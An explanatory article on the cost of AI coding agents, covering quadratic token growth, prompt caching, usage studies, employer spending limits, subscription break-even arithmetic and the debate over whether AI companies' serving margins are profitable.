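A programming *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a file search or a test run and rereading its growing context each time. Its inputs are very long and its answers very short. A chat message usually takes one call to the model, while an instruction to an agent can take dozens.

### One task, many calls

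Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a test that fails because of a date format. The model runs on the operator's servers, and a program on the developer's machine carries out the model's commands.

1. The program sends the model its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the developer's message. The model answers with a short command to search the code for date functions.
2. The program runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends all of it back. The model answers with a command to open one of the files.
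3. The program adds the contents of the file and sends everything again. The model writes a change to the file.
4. The program makes the change, runs the test and sends everything again with the result. If the test passes, the model writes a short report. If it fails, the model writes another change and the loop continues.

The developer typed one message, but the operator received at least four requests, each containing all the text of the one before.

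If the first call has 10,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000, the total input over n calls is 10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1):

| Model calls | Length of the last call | Total input | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | 28,000 |
| 20 | 48,000 | 580,000 | 48,000 |
| 40 | 88,000 | 1,960,000 | 88,000 |
| 80 | 168,000 | 7,120,000 | 168,000 |

Doubling the number of calls from 40 to 80 multiplies the total by 3.6, because the n² term soon outweighs the other. With prefix caching, the server runs prefill only on the 168,000 new tokens instead of all 7.12 million. The customer still pays for the cached tokens, but at a lower rate. At the list prices of Claude Opus 4.8, the input for 80 calls costs $35.60 without caching and about $4.50 with it.

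Two conversations of 40 calls each have a total input of 3.92 million tokens, 45% less than one conversation of 80 calls. Anthropic therefore advises developers who use Claude Code, its programming agent, to clear the conversation before starting an unrelated task. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the agent also replaces the history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. This caps the length of each call, so the total input then grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

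### What 43 developers used

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published records in *TraceLab* of 43 developers' work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The records cover 4,265 sessions, 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. They come from the group's own daily work, so most of the users are probably researchers, and engineers at a large company may work differently.

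| Tokens per model call | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 119,000 | 875 | 214 |
| Average | 147,000 | 6,550 | 523 |

The average for new input is much higher than the median because a few calls reprocess a whole conversation. Calls with at least 10,000 new tokens are rare but account for more than 70% of all new input.

Overall, 95.7% of input tokens came from a cache. The rate was 97.5% when a tool result triggered the call but 84.4% when the developer did, because people often pause long enough for the cache to expire. Misses began after gaps of five minutes, and after gaps of an hour almost every call missed.

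If the cache is dropped during one of these pauses, processing a typical Claude context of 126,000 tokens again costs 79 cents at Opus prices, compared with 6 cents to reread it from the cache. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping every cache through the developers' pauses would have cut the total bill by up to 12.8%.

Only 19% of the tokens that the servers processed as new input were new to the conversation. Pauses explain much of the repetition, but the servers' design seems to add to it. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the servers appear to discard the cache for each answer and process that answer again as part of the next call's input. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this lets the machines that run decode avoid writing to shared storage.

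At list prices, the costs were:

| | Median | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | $0.07 | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.72 |
| Task (one instruction from the developer) | $0.33 | $1.01 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $13.40 | $178 |

The average session cost 16 times as much as the median one. Half of the sessions contained a single task, while the longest 1% had at least 137. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each, so they made up at least 18% of the total bill.

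At list prices, rereading cached context accounted for 59.5% of the bill, other input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. These are not shares of what the calls cost Anthropic or OpenAI to serve, and they depend heavily on how a seller sets its prices. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal input rate in TraceLab's price list, but a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. At that model's prices, the same tokens would cost about the same in total, but rereading would account for only a quarter of the bill.

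### Coding and chat traffic compared

In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code sessions from their own laboratory with a public collection of chatbot conversations. The ratio of input to output was about 21 times as high in the coding sessions, counting all the input the model would have to process without a cache. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many model calls as the developers did.

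The median session in the CacheWise records lasted 36 minutes, compared with 5 minutes in TraceLab. The CacheWise records contain only 10 million tokens, against TraceLab's 55 billion, so a handful of people's habits could explain the difference. Both studies found that tool results trigger most calls and each call rereads a long context.

### Spending more rarely helps

In both sets of records, developers chose their own tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead gave eight models the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real reports of software faults. Every model attempted each task four times with the same agent program.

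On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question. Bai and colleagues attribute this to "exponential growth" of the input, but when the context grows by a similar amount at each step, the total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in the example above. The difference in cost is much smaller than the difference in tokens because most of the extra tokens are cheap cached ones.

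The same model could use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run of a task as in another, though the most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many as the cheapest. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files.

This doesn't show that a lower spending limit would be harmless. An agent that makes an early mistake may run longer and fail more often, and stopping it sooner would only make the failure cheaper. Still, none of the models seemed able to detect a task it couldn't solve. On the 100 tasks that all eight failed, GPT-5 used somewhat under 500,000 more tokens than on the tasks that all eight solved, and Kimi K2 used about 2 million more.

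Bai and colleagues also asked the models to estimate their token use in advance. The estimates were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Human experts' ratings of difficulty did not predict token use well either. Of the tasks experts expected to take a programmer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. An operator therefore can't tell from a developer's first message whether the work will cost ten cents or ten dollars.

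Newer models have since superseded all eight. They may waste less, but developers also give them longer tasks. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects in which runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, about twice the average for a TraceLab session.

### A day of chat and a day of agent use

Suppose a chat user has two conversations in a day, sends ten messages in each, and writes 100 tokens per message. Each answer is 400 tokens long, and the model reads the whole conversation each time without a cache. A developer's agent, meanwhile, makes 100 calls of the average size in TraceLab. If both use Claude Opus 4.8, the day looks like this:

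| | Chat user | Agent user |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 20 | 100 |
| Input tokens | 47,000 | 15.4 million |
| Of these, cached | none | 14.7 million |
| Output tokens | 8,000 | 52,000 |
| Cost at list prices | $0.44 | $12.76 |

The agent user has more than 300 times as much input as the chat user but only six and a half times as much output, and costs 29 times as much. The gap may be wider in practice, because Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* recommends the cheaper Sonnet as the default model for chat and Opus for Claude Code. The day of chat would cost 26 cents on Sonnet 4.6, and the agent user on Opus would cost nearly 50 times as much.

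The cost of a hundred calls a day is close to what companies report. Anthropic says Claude Code costs its business customers an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 per developer a month, and that 90% of users stay below $30 a day. It also warns that one debugging session can use more than a day of chat. TraceLab's median session, at 61 cents, costs more than the day of chat in the example.

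In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave a lower estimate, an average of $6 a day and no more than $12 for 90% of users. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, dates the change to 15 April 2026 and reports that Anthropic said the new figure reflects usage data, not a price increase. Developers may also have moved to more expensive models, since the old monthly estimate assumed Sonnet 4 and Opus now costs two thirds more per token than Sonnet. The increase therefore does not reliably measure how much more work developers give their agents.

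### What employers allow

By mid-2026 many companies had limited what each employee could spend on AI. For *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 businesses and found monthly budgets from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars. News reports describe limits at three large firms: Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), Kay's *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push*, and Constantin's *Apple cuts engineers' daily AI budgets as it reins in spending* (2026).

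| Employer | Limit per person | Per month, roughly | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large US aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 a month | $250 | Huang and colleagues |
| Tesla | $200 a week | $870 | Kay |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each coding tool | $3,000 with two tools | Bloomberg |
| Workday and Stripe | about $2,000 a month | $2,000 | Huang and colleagues |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day, formerly $300 | $4,200 | Constantin |

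The monthly figure for Apple assumes 21 working days, and Apple may cut the allowance again, to $100 a day. Willison thinks Uber's limit hints at what the tools are worth to Uber. For an engineer with two tools, the limit comes to $36,000 a year.

A limit is a poor guide to typical use, though, because at many of the companies Huang and colleagues spoke to, most employees came nowhere near theirs. A few people use far more. Before Tesla introduced its limit, software engineers there often used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week. Some employees at the aerospace manufacturer spent their $250 in four days.

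Companies' spending on AI per employee varies just as widely. Huang and colleagues cite data from Ramp, which manages corporate spending, showing that its median customer spends $136 per employee a year, a customer at the 90th percentile about $7,300, and one at the 99th almost $90,000.

The most extreme case they report is from Meta, where an employee built a ranking of the heaviest users. The top user had used about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, five times the total recorded for TraceLab's 43 developers. If the calls were the same average size as TraceLab's, this person's agents made one every 1.4 seconds, day and night, at a list price of roughly $200,000 for the month. Some employees had agents do pointless research to climb the ranking, so the figure shows what one user can consume more than what useful work requires.

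### Why the number of users says little

A chat service can estimate its load from the number of users because people need time to read and type and usually hold one conversation at a time. An agent can send requests without waiting for a person to read or type, and one programmer can run several agents at once.

In TraceLab, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, and the median pause before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes. During a task, the model was generating about 41% of the time, and tools were running for most of the rest. An agent that works without a break therefore has about 0.41 requests in progress on average.

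Developers can also run several agents at once. Anthropic offers *agent teams*, in which several copies of Claude Code share a job, each with its own context. It estimates that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its members plan their work before starting.

The 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 gives an idea of what this does to the number of users per server. With Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware, the rack can handle about 10,000 requests of 8,000 tokens at an acceptable speed, but only about 660 at the agent's average of 154,000 tokens. If people spread their use evenly over an eight-hour day, it could serve:

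| Kind of use | Requests at once | Requests in progress per person, on average | People per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 20 messages a day | 10,000 | 0.008 | 1.3 million |
| One agent, 100 calls a day | 660 | 0.05 | 13,000 |
| One agent working non-stop | 660 | 0.41 | 1,600 |
| Ten agents working non-stop | 660 | 4.1 | 160 |

A real service could handle far fewer people than each row shows, because use is concentrated at peak times and operators leave room for surges. A model with sparse attention would narrow the gap between chat and agents. But an operator might count the customers in all four rows as daily users, even though the number that fit on a rack differs by a factor of about 8,000.

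An operator with many customers can still plan around average use. Anthropic suggests that a company with 200 Claude Code users reserve 20,000 tokens per minute per user, and that larger companies reserve less per user, because a smaller share of a big team tends to use the tool at the same time. On a team that runs its own server, one person with ten agents can use more capacity than everyone else combined, so the team is better off planning for the number of agents running at once and the length of their contexts.

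### Memory held while tools run

When an agent waits for a tool, its request is no longer in progress, but its cache still occupies memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate how many paused conversations an operator has to keep for each one in which the model is generating:

paused conversations per active one = (average wait for the developer + average wait for a tool) / average generation time

Each wait counts only up to the time at which the operator deletes the cache. On the Kimi rack, with 660 requests in progress, this gives:

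| Caches deleted after | Input found in the cache | Paused conversations per active one | Conversations held on the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 | 1,150 |
| 5 minutes | 94% | 1.9 | 1,900 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 | 4,000 |

The rack has memory for about 2,400 conversations of this length. It can keep caches for five minutes, but to keep them for an hour, the operator would have to move many of them to cheaper storage or serve fewer agents. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's caches for an hour on subscriptions and, by default, for five minutes when customers pay by the token.

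A better choice of which caches to delete would also help. Serving programs commonly delete the cache that has gone unused the longest, but that cache may be needed again soon if its agent's tool call is about to finish. In TraceLab, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of the time that tools were running, so most caches are needed again almost at once and a few sit unused for a long time.

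Tiwari and colleagues built a system that predicts the wait from the agent's command. Listing the files in a folder takes a fraction of a second, while running a set of tests can take much longer. The system keeps the caches it expects the server to need soonest and gives priority to requests whose caches are already in memory. On the recorded sessions, it reduced cache deletions by a factor of 2 to 2.6 and completed sessions up to 3.5 times faster.

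### Can agents work at night?

Much agent use has to happen while the developer is at work. The median task in TraceLab took 38 seconds and the average was 4.3 minutes, and a developer waiting for a result won't delay the task until night. Longer jobs that need no supervision, such as updating a large collection of files, could run at night on servers that would otherwise be idle.

Ordinary batch processing works poorly for such jobs because each call depends on the result of the previous one. With a wait of up to two hours per call, a job of 100 calls could take more than eight days. The cache would probably also expire between calls. At Opus prices, the median TraceLab call costs 7 cents with its cache intact, but would cost 30 cents at half price without a cache.

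The whole job therefore has to start in a quiet period and run at normal speed, which keeps its cache in use. Off-peak prices like DeepSeek's make this cheaper, though the developer has to choose the hours. The developer also has to approve the agent's commands in advance, or the agent may stop at the first request for approval and wait until morning.

Unattended agents can also add to the load day and night. A scheduled task in Claude Code runs at its set interval even when nobody is using the session, and it sends the full context each time. If a task with 126,000 tokens of context runs every hour and the cache lasts five minutes, each run processes the whole context again. This costs about $19 a day at Opus prices, more than the average developer's daily use. Two thirds of those runs fall outside an eight-hour working day and may use capacity that would otherwise be idle, but the other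 third add to the peak load.

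## Subscriptions, metered prices and whether they cover serving costs

Developers and large companies mostly pay by the token through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model. Individuals and small firms mostly pay a flat monthly price, although serving one subscriber can cost thousands of times as much as serving another on the same plan.

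### A hundred subscribers

Suppose a provider charges P dollars a month, an ordinary subscriber costs L dollars to serve, and a heavy user costs H dollars. If heavy users make up a share h of all subscribers, the provider breaks even when

h = (P − L) / (H − L)

Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month and use the service like the chat user in the earlier comparison, whose day cost 44 cents at list prices. If serving costs the provider a quarter of the list price, each subscriber costs it $3.30 a month, and it has $1,670 of its $2,000 in revenue left after serving costs.

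Now two of them start running coding agents, two each, without a break through every working day. An agent makes about 800 calls in eight hours, at roughly 13 cents each in list prices, so each of these two people costs the provider about $1,070 a month:

| Subscribers running agents all day | Revenue | Serving cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $330 | $1,670 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $600 |
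| 2 | $2,000 | $2,460 | −$460 |

The break-even share is 1.6%, so the provider can afford one such user in a hundred but not two. The typical subscriber still costs $3.30, and a provider that looked only at its median user would notice nothing wrong. (These amounts are average costs, so they fit people who add to the peak. Agents that run at night on idle machines cost far less.)

A flat price also attracts heavy users, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. At list prices, the agent user would pay about $4,300 a month and the chat user about $13, so the subscription is a poor deal for the chat user unless they value the app and a predictable bill. Raising the price can make the problem worse, because users who cost little to serve are the most likely to leave. If the provider raised the price to $25 and 30 light users left, its monthly loss would grow from $460 to about $610.

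Subscribers pay nothing extra for the next token, so they have no reason to clear an old conversation, choose a smaller model or stop an agent that keeps editing the same file. Customers who pay by the token do have a reason, but a seller who charges that way has less reason to keep answers short.

### What a fully used plan costs the provider

Providers therefore limit how much a subscriber can use. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought the main OpenAI and Anthropic plans, ran long coding and agent tasks until each reached its weekly limit, and priced the tokens at API rates. It also estimated the share of the allowance at which the provider stops making money on a subscriber. 科技刀哥 (2026), in *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力*, reports the results, and dividing each plan's price by its break-even share gives the cost of full use:

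| Plan | Value at API prices if fully used | Break-even share of the allowance | Implied cost of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro, $20 | | about 20% | $100 |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 | | 11.4% | $175 |
| Claude Max, $200 | about $8,000 | about 10% | $2,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, $200 | about $14,000 | 5.7% | $3,500 |

For both $200 plans, the implied cost is a quarter of the API value, so SemiAnalysis seems to have assumed that the companies earn a gross margin of about 75% on API tokens. The $14,000 in TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) is what a customer would have paid for the same tokens through the API, though the article treats it as OpenAI's cost. Even at a quarter of that amount, a subscriber who uses the plan's full allowance costs OpenAI many times the subscription price.

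Plans stay profitable mainly because of their usage limits. If the provider in the example capped each agent user's serving cost at $100, roughly as Claude Pro's allowance does, it would keep about $1,480 a month. It could then afford 17 such users in a hundred.

### GitHub Copilot moves to credits

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, used to meter requests. Each interaction with a model used one "premium request", multiplied by a factor that depended on the model. In April 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that it would charge for tokens instead from 1 June. It explained that a quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had paid much of the difference in serving costs and called this "no longer sustainable".

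The subscription prices stayed the same, but each plan now includes monthly credits. An individual on the $10 plan gets $10 of credits, and a firm on Copilot Business gets $19 of credits for each $19 seat. Input, output and cached tokens use up credits at each model's API price. When the credits run out, the customer either pays for more or stops, whereas previously users could carry on with a cheaper model.

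GitHub left two features unmetered: code completions, which propose the next few words as the programmer types, and "Next Edit" suggestions, which propose the next change. The announcement gives no reason, but both features need only short answers, and the number of requests is limited by how much the programmer types, which is not true of an agent.

A $19 allowance would cover about a day and a half of agent use at $13 per active day, the average Anthropic reports for Claude Code's business customers. It would pay for 58 tasks at the median cost in the TraceLab records, or 19 at the average cost.

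Firms can pool their credits. A firm with 100 developers on Copilot Business has $1,900 of credits a month. If 99 of them use $10 each and one uses $500, the total is $1,490 and the firm pays nothing extra. With separate allowances, it would pay an extra $481 for the heavy user while $891 of the others' credits went unused. Pooling therefore reduces GitHub's revenue, but it makes the change easier for firms to accept. The extra credits that GitHub gave existing business customers for June, July and August also made it easier to accept, raising the allowance per user from $19 to $30 on Copilot Business and from $39 to $70 on the other plan.

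Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep the old system until their plans ended, but GitHub raised their multipliers, which set how many premium requests each request counts as. The multiplier went from 3 to 27 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.33 to 6 for GPT-5.4 mini, but stayed the same for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the new multipliers are closer to what an average request costs, Copilot had been undercharging most for the models that people like to use for agents. GitHub doesn't publish its calculation, and it may also have wanted annual subscribers to switch.

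### Limits from 2025 to late 2026

Other providers had made similar changes earlier. In June 2025 Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, replaced a quota of 500 requests a month with an allowance in dollars, which subscribers spend at the model makers' API prices. Many ran out much sooner than they expected, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds. In August Anthropic added weekly limits to its plans, on top of the limits that reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and mentioned that some people ran Claude Code around the clock.

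In April 2026, Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agent programs from running them on its flat-rate plans. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists this among a series of restrictions. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus, subscribers could use it for two weeks before they had to pay by the token. By October, subscribers could use up to half of their plan's allowance on its successor, Fable 5.1.

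OpenAI later tightened its plans. Its $200 plan had offered about twice as many tokens per dollar as the $100 plan, which offered about twice as many as the $20 plan for its top model, GPT-6 Astra. The heaviest users got the biggest discount. In late September, OpenAI halved the $200 plan's tokens for new subscribers and added a $500 plan. The $100, $200 and $500 plans now all offer the same number of tokens per dollar.

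Parekh reports that in a second SemiAnalysis test, a $200 plan from Anthropic or OpenAI then bought a similar amount of the company's top model at API prices, about $2,500 of Fable 5.1 (up to its cap) or $2,900 of GPT-6 Astra. For the models one level down, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's plans were worth about five times as much as OpenAI's. Part of that gap arose because OpenAI had cut Sol's API price without changing the number of tokens in its plans, which lowered the plans' dollar value although subscribers could do as much as before. Changes in "API value" are therefore a poor guide to changes in the subsidy.

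Competition also makes it harder for providers to tighten usage limits. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, attribute part of the growth of OpenAI's Codex to OpenAI regularly resetting subscribers' limits early. They write that this forced Anthropic to withdraw planned cuts to its own subscriptions several times.

Subscribers object that they cannot tell how long an allowance will last. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collects complaints from online forums. One Copilot user wrote that two requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the highest reasoning setting, used up a month's allowance and cost almost $8 more. A Cursor subscriber on the $200 plan reported that using Opus 5.5 to make one small change to an app took 21% of the month's quota. People post when they are annoyed, so these complaints are weak evidence of how often this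 happens.

The complaint has a real basis, though, because a task's token use is hard to predict, as Bai and colleagues found. A balance in dollars shows users exactly how much they have left, but not how much the next task will cost. Limits that change every few months, or reset early without notice, add to the uncertainty.

### The case that tokens sell for more than they cost

Subscriptions are cheap compared with API prices. Whether API prices cover the cost of serving is a separate dispute, and one way to approach it is to look at the hardware.

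At standard prices, Anthropic charges 10.4 cents for a Claude Fable 5.2 request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Serving a request of that size on the corrected Kimi rack at on-demand rents costs about 1.1 cents with 100 requests in the batch, and about 0.04 cents with 10,000. Even with the smaller batch, Fable would need more than nine times as much machine time as Kimi K2.6 before its price failed to cover that cost. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, and the rent in this example is probably too low, but the gap leaves a lot of room for error. It supports Goedecke's view that selling tokens can be good business.

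Companies that host open-weight models provide another kind of evidence. They did not train the models and have no training cost to recover, and their customers can switch to another host with the same model. Competition ought to push their prices towards the cost of serving. Around the end of 2024, these were the prices per million tokens, for three tokens of input to one of output:

| Model | Cheapest host | Median | Most expensive |
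|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |

If the cheapest host breaks even, its price at least covers the cost of serving in a well-run operation. The lowest prices for nine models fitted a line of 3 cents plus 2 cents for every ten billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16 on the same mix of input and output, which on that line is the price of a dense model with about 8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, among the largest downloadable models, has 2.8 trillion and uses only some of them for each token. Hardware and software have improved since the line was fitted nearly two years ago, so the comparison should, if anything, understate Anthropic's margin.

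The assumption that the cheapest host breaks even is weak. In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) argues that the lowest market prices are below the cost of serving. A host with investor funding can sell at a loss for years to win customers.

The wide spread of prices also shows that competition is far from perfect. Hosts differ in speed, reliability, numerical precision and what they do with customers' data, and some expensive hosts may have few customers at list price. Costs depend on how much of its server capacity each host uses, so one host can make a profit at a price that causes another a heavy loss.

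The prices of reasoning models suggest more clearly that a high price need not reflect a high cost. Du points out that OpenAI's o1, the first widely sold reasoning model, cost $15 per million input tokens, and that DeepSeek released R1 a few months later at $0.55. DeepSeek's theoretical margin suggests that even this price was well above the cost of serving. The two models were not identical, but a 27-fold price difference is hard to explain by cost alone.

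### Reported margins

The companies' own figures are more direct evidence, but they deduct different costs. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* gives OpenAI's *compute margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* compares it with the figure Anthropic expected. Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026) gives Anthropic's *gross margin*, which also deducts other costs of sales.

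In October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the company's revenue and total computing spending from an amended version. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* reports SemiAnalysis's reading of the first version, including an inference margin of 85%.

| Company and period | Costs deducted from revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Running models for paying users | about 35% |
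| OpenAI, end of 2024 | Running models for paying users | about 52% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Running models for paying users | about 70% |
| Anthropic, end of 2025, expected | Running models for paying users | 53% |
| Anthropic, 2025, projected | Inference and other costs of sales | 40% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All computing and infrastructure | 42% |
| Anthropic, October 2026, SemiAnalysis | Inference | 85% |

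In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo treats the 85% as an answer to people who doubt that the business works. The lower figure of 42% may be better evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's accounts and doesn't require an estimate of how the company divides its chips between customers and research. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on all computing and had $17 billion in revenue. Serving all users, including subscribers and free users, was part of that spending, so it cost at most 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

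In another newsletter, Parekh calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic's spending on computing fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue at the beginning of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. An outsider with only the 2025 figure could not have ruled out that the company was selling tokens at a loss.

Comparing the two companies' margins is risky because they count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys Claude this way, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI has counted only its share of such sales. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that this difference would draw much attention. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving costs $30. After serving costs, a seller that counts the full payment has $70 of its $100 in revenue left, or 70%, while one that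 counts only its share has $50 of $80, or 62.5%.

### The case from losses and subsidies

Sceptics ask why OpenAI, with 900 million weekly users, loses more than it takes in if serving is as profitable as the companies suggest. In *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*, Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the industry, calculates that OpenAI lost about $6.95 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* notes that this loss already leaves out stock-based pay.

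The compute margin leaves out the cost of serving free users, which OpenAI forecast at $3.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4.5 billion for paying users. At a compute margin of 70%, serving paying users costs 30 cents per dollar of revenue. In the same proportion, free users would add 26 cents, reducing the margin to about 44%. Treating this cost as marketing doesn't change what a company spends on chips, but it may be reasonable because some free users later pay or see advertisements.

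Gross margin can depend heavily on how inference costs are categorised. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined the economics of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* and later had to revise their estimates, raising the cost of inference and taking the computing for free users out of sales and marketing. The Information reports that some start-ups book part of their inference as marketing, which improves their gross margin without changing the loss.

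Serving costs have also been higher than planned. Anthropic's were 23% above its projection for 2025, which lowered its gross margin forecast from 50% to 40%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in the same year, partly because it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

Cursor did worse than either. In the quarter ending in January 2026, its gross margin was minus 23%, so serving customers cost it $1.23 for every dollar they paid. But Cursor paid other companies for many of the models it offered, so its costs included their profit. A reseller can sell tokens below cost while the model's developer earns a good margin on the same tokens.

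Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing it uses to serve customers. On those numbers, an hour of chip time earns six times as much from other customers as from subscribers. During a shortage, that difference is an opportunity cost of serving subscribers.

Subscriptions as a group may still cover their serving costs. If SemiAnalysis's inference margin of 85% is right, serving all customers costs Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of total revenue. The subscriptions' 40% share of that cost is 6 cents, and they bring in 10 cents. They may bring in more, because Sacra puts them at 21% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. "Subsidised" here means cheaper than the API, and a plan can be much cheaper than the API and still cover its cost.

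The sceptics' best argument is that developers have to keep training new models. A company could in theory stop and live off the income from serving, but its customers would soon leave for a better model. By SemiAnalysis's reading of the prospectus, models released since April brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If a model sells well for only a few months, its developer has to pay for the next one out of the margin on tokens, however healthy that margin is. This is a serious doubt about the business, but it doesn't affect whether one more request costs more to serve than its price.

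### Why OpenAI's loss doesn't settle it

OpenAI's loss in the first quarter of 2026 means that its costs came to about $12.65 billion. They include training and research along with serving, and very different divisions of that total would produce the same loss. Two hypothetical ones are:

| | Profitable serving | Unprofitable serving |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Serving paying users | $1.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
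| Training, research, free users, staff and the rest | $10.95 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Loss | $6.95 billion | $6.95 billion |

OpenAI could stop the loss in the first column, at least for a while, by spending less on research, but every new customer would add to the loss in the second. OpenAI's reported compute margin of 70% fits the first column, but that figure is a year old and comes from a leak. OpenAI has not published accounts like those in Anthropic's prospectus.

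Even good accounts leave the cost of growth uncertain. SemiAnalysis puts Anthropic's incremental gross margin near 90%, which would mean each extra dollar of revenue adds only about 10 cents of cost. But Sacra's figures show Anthropic's revenue rising by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters and its spending on computing rising by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that extra spending went to research, and Anthropic attributes most of the fall in its margin to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

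The 90% figure is the better guide to the cost of serving alone, if the estimate behind it is sound. But when chips are short, growth can require expensive capacity like that which Anthropic bought, so the long-run marginal cost of its new customers was probably higher than 10 cents per dollar. The accounts don't show how the third quarter's computing was split between serving and research, so they can't be used to estimate that cost much more precisely.

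### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Token prices have fallen steeply since OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 at $60 per million input tokens. By early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents per million and gave much better answers. Du sorts models into price classes and finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These rates are rough because prices within each class vary a lot. Du finds no steady decline for the most expensive models, where each new generation has tended to sell at a high price again.

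A user's bill depends on the price per token, the tokens per task and the number of tasks. If the price falls to a fifth and the user's agents use ten times as many tokens, the bill doubles. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that usage of the company's small Luna model rose tenfold after a price cut in the summer of 2026. If the cut was less than 90%, revenue from the model went up.

Anthropic's customers show the same effect on a larger scale. The prospectus reports a *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic lowered some of its prices over the same period, and it estimates that this reduced its revenue by $600 million between the second and third quarters. Some of the growth comes from customers giving Claude to more of their employees, so spending per person grew less than ninefold.

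The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this burden will last. He says *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. To benefit from the training, the operator must generate those longer outputs for every task. Unlike the training itself, they raise the cost of each use.

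Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this for a new model but argues that the cost then falls. Smaller models catch up with older large ones, developers can train models to reason in fewer words, and chips and serving software improve. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that together these changes cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

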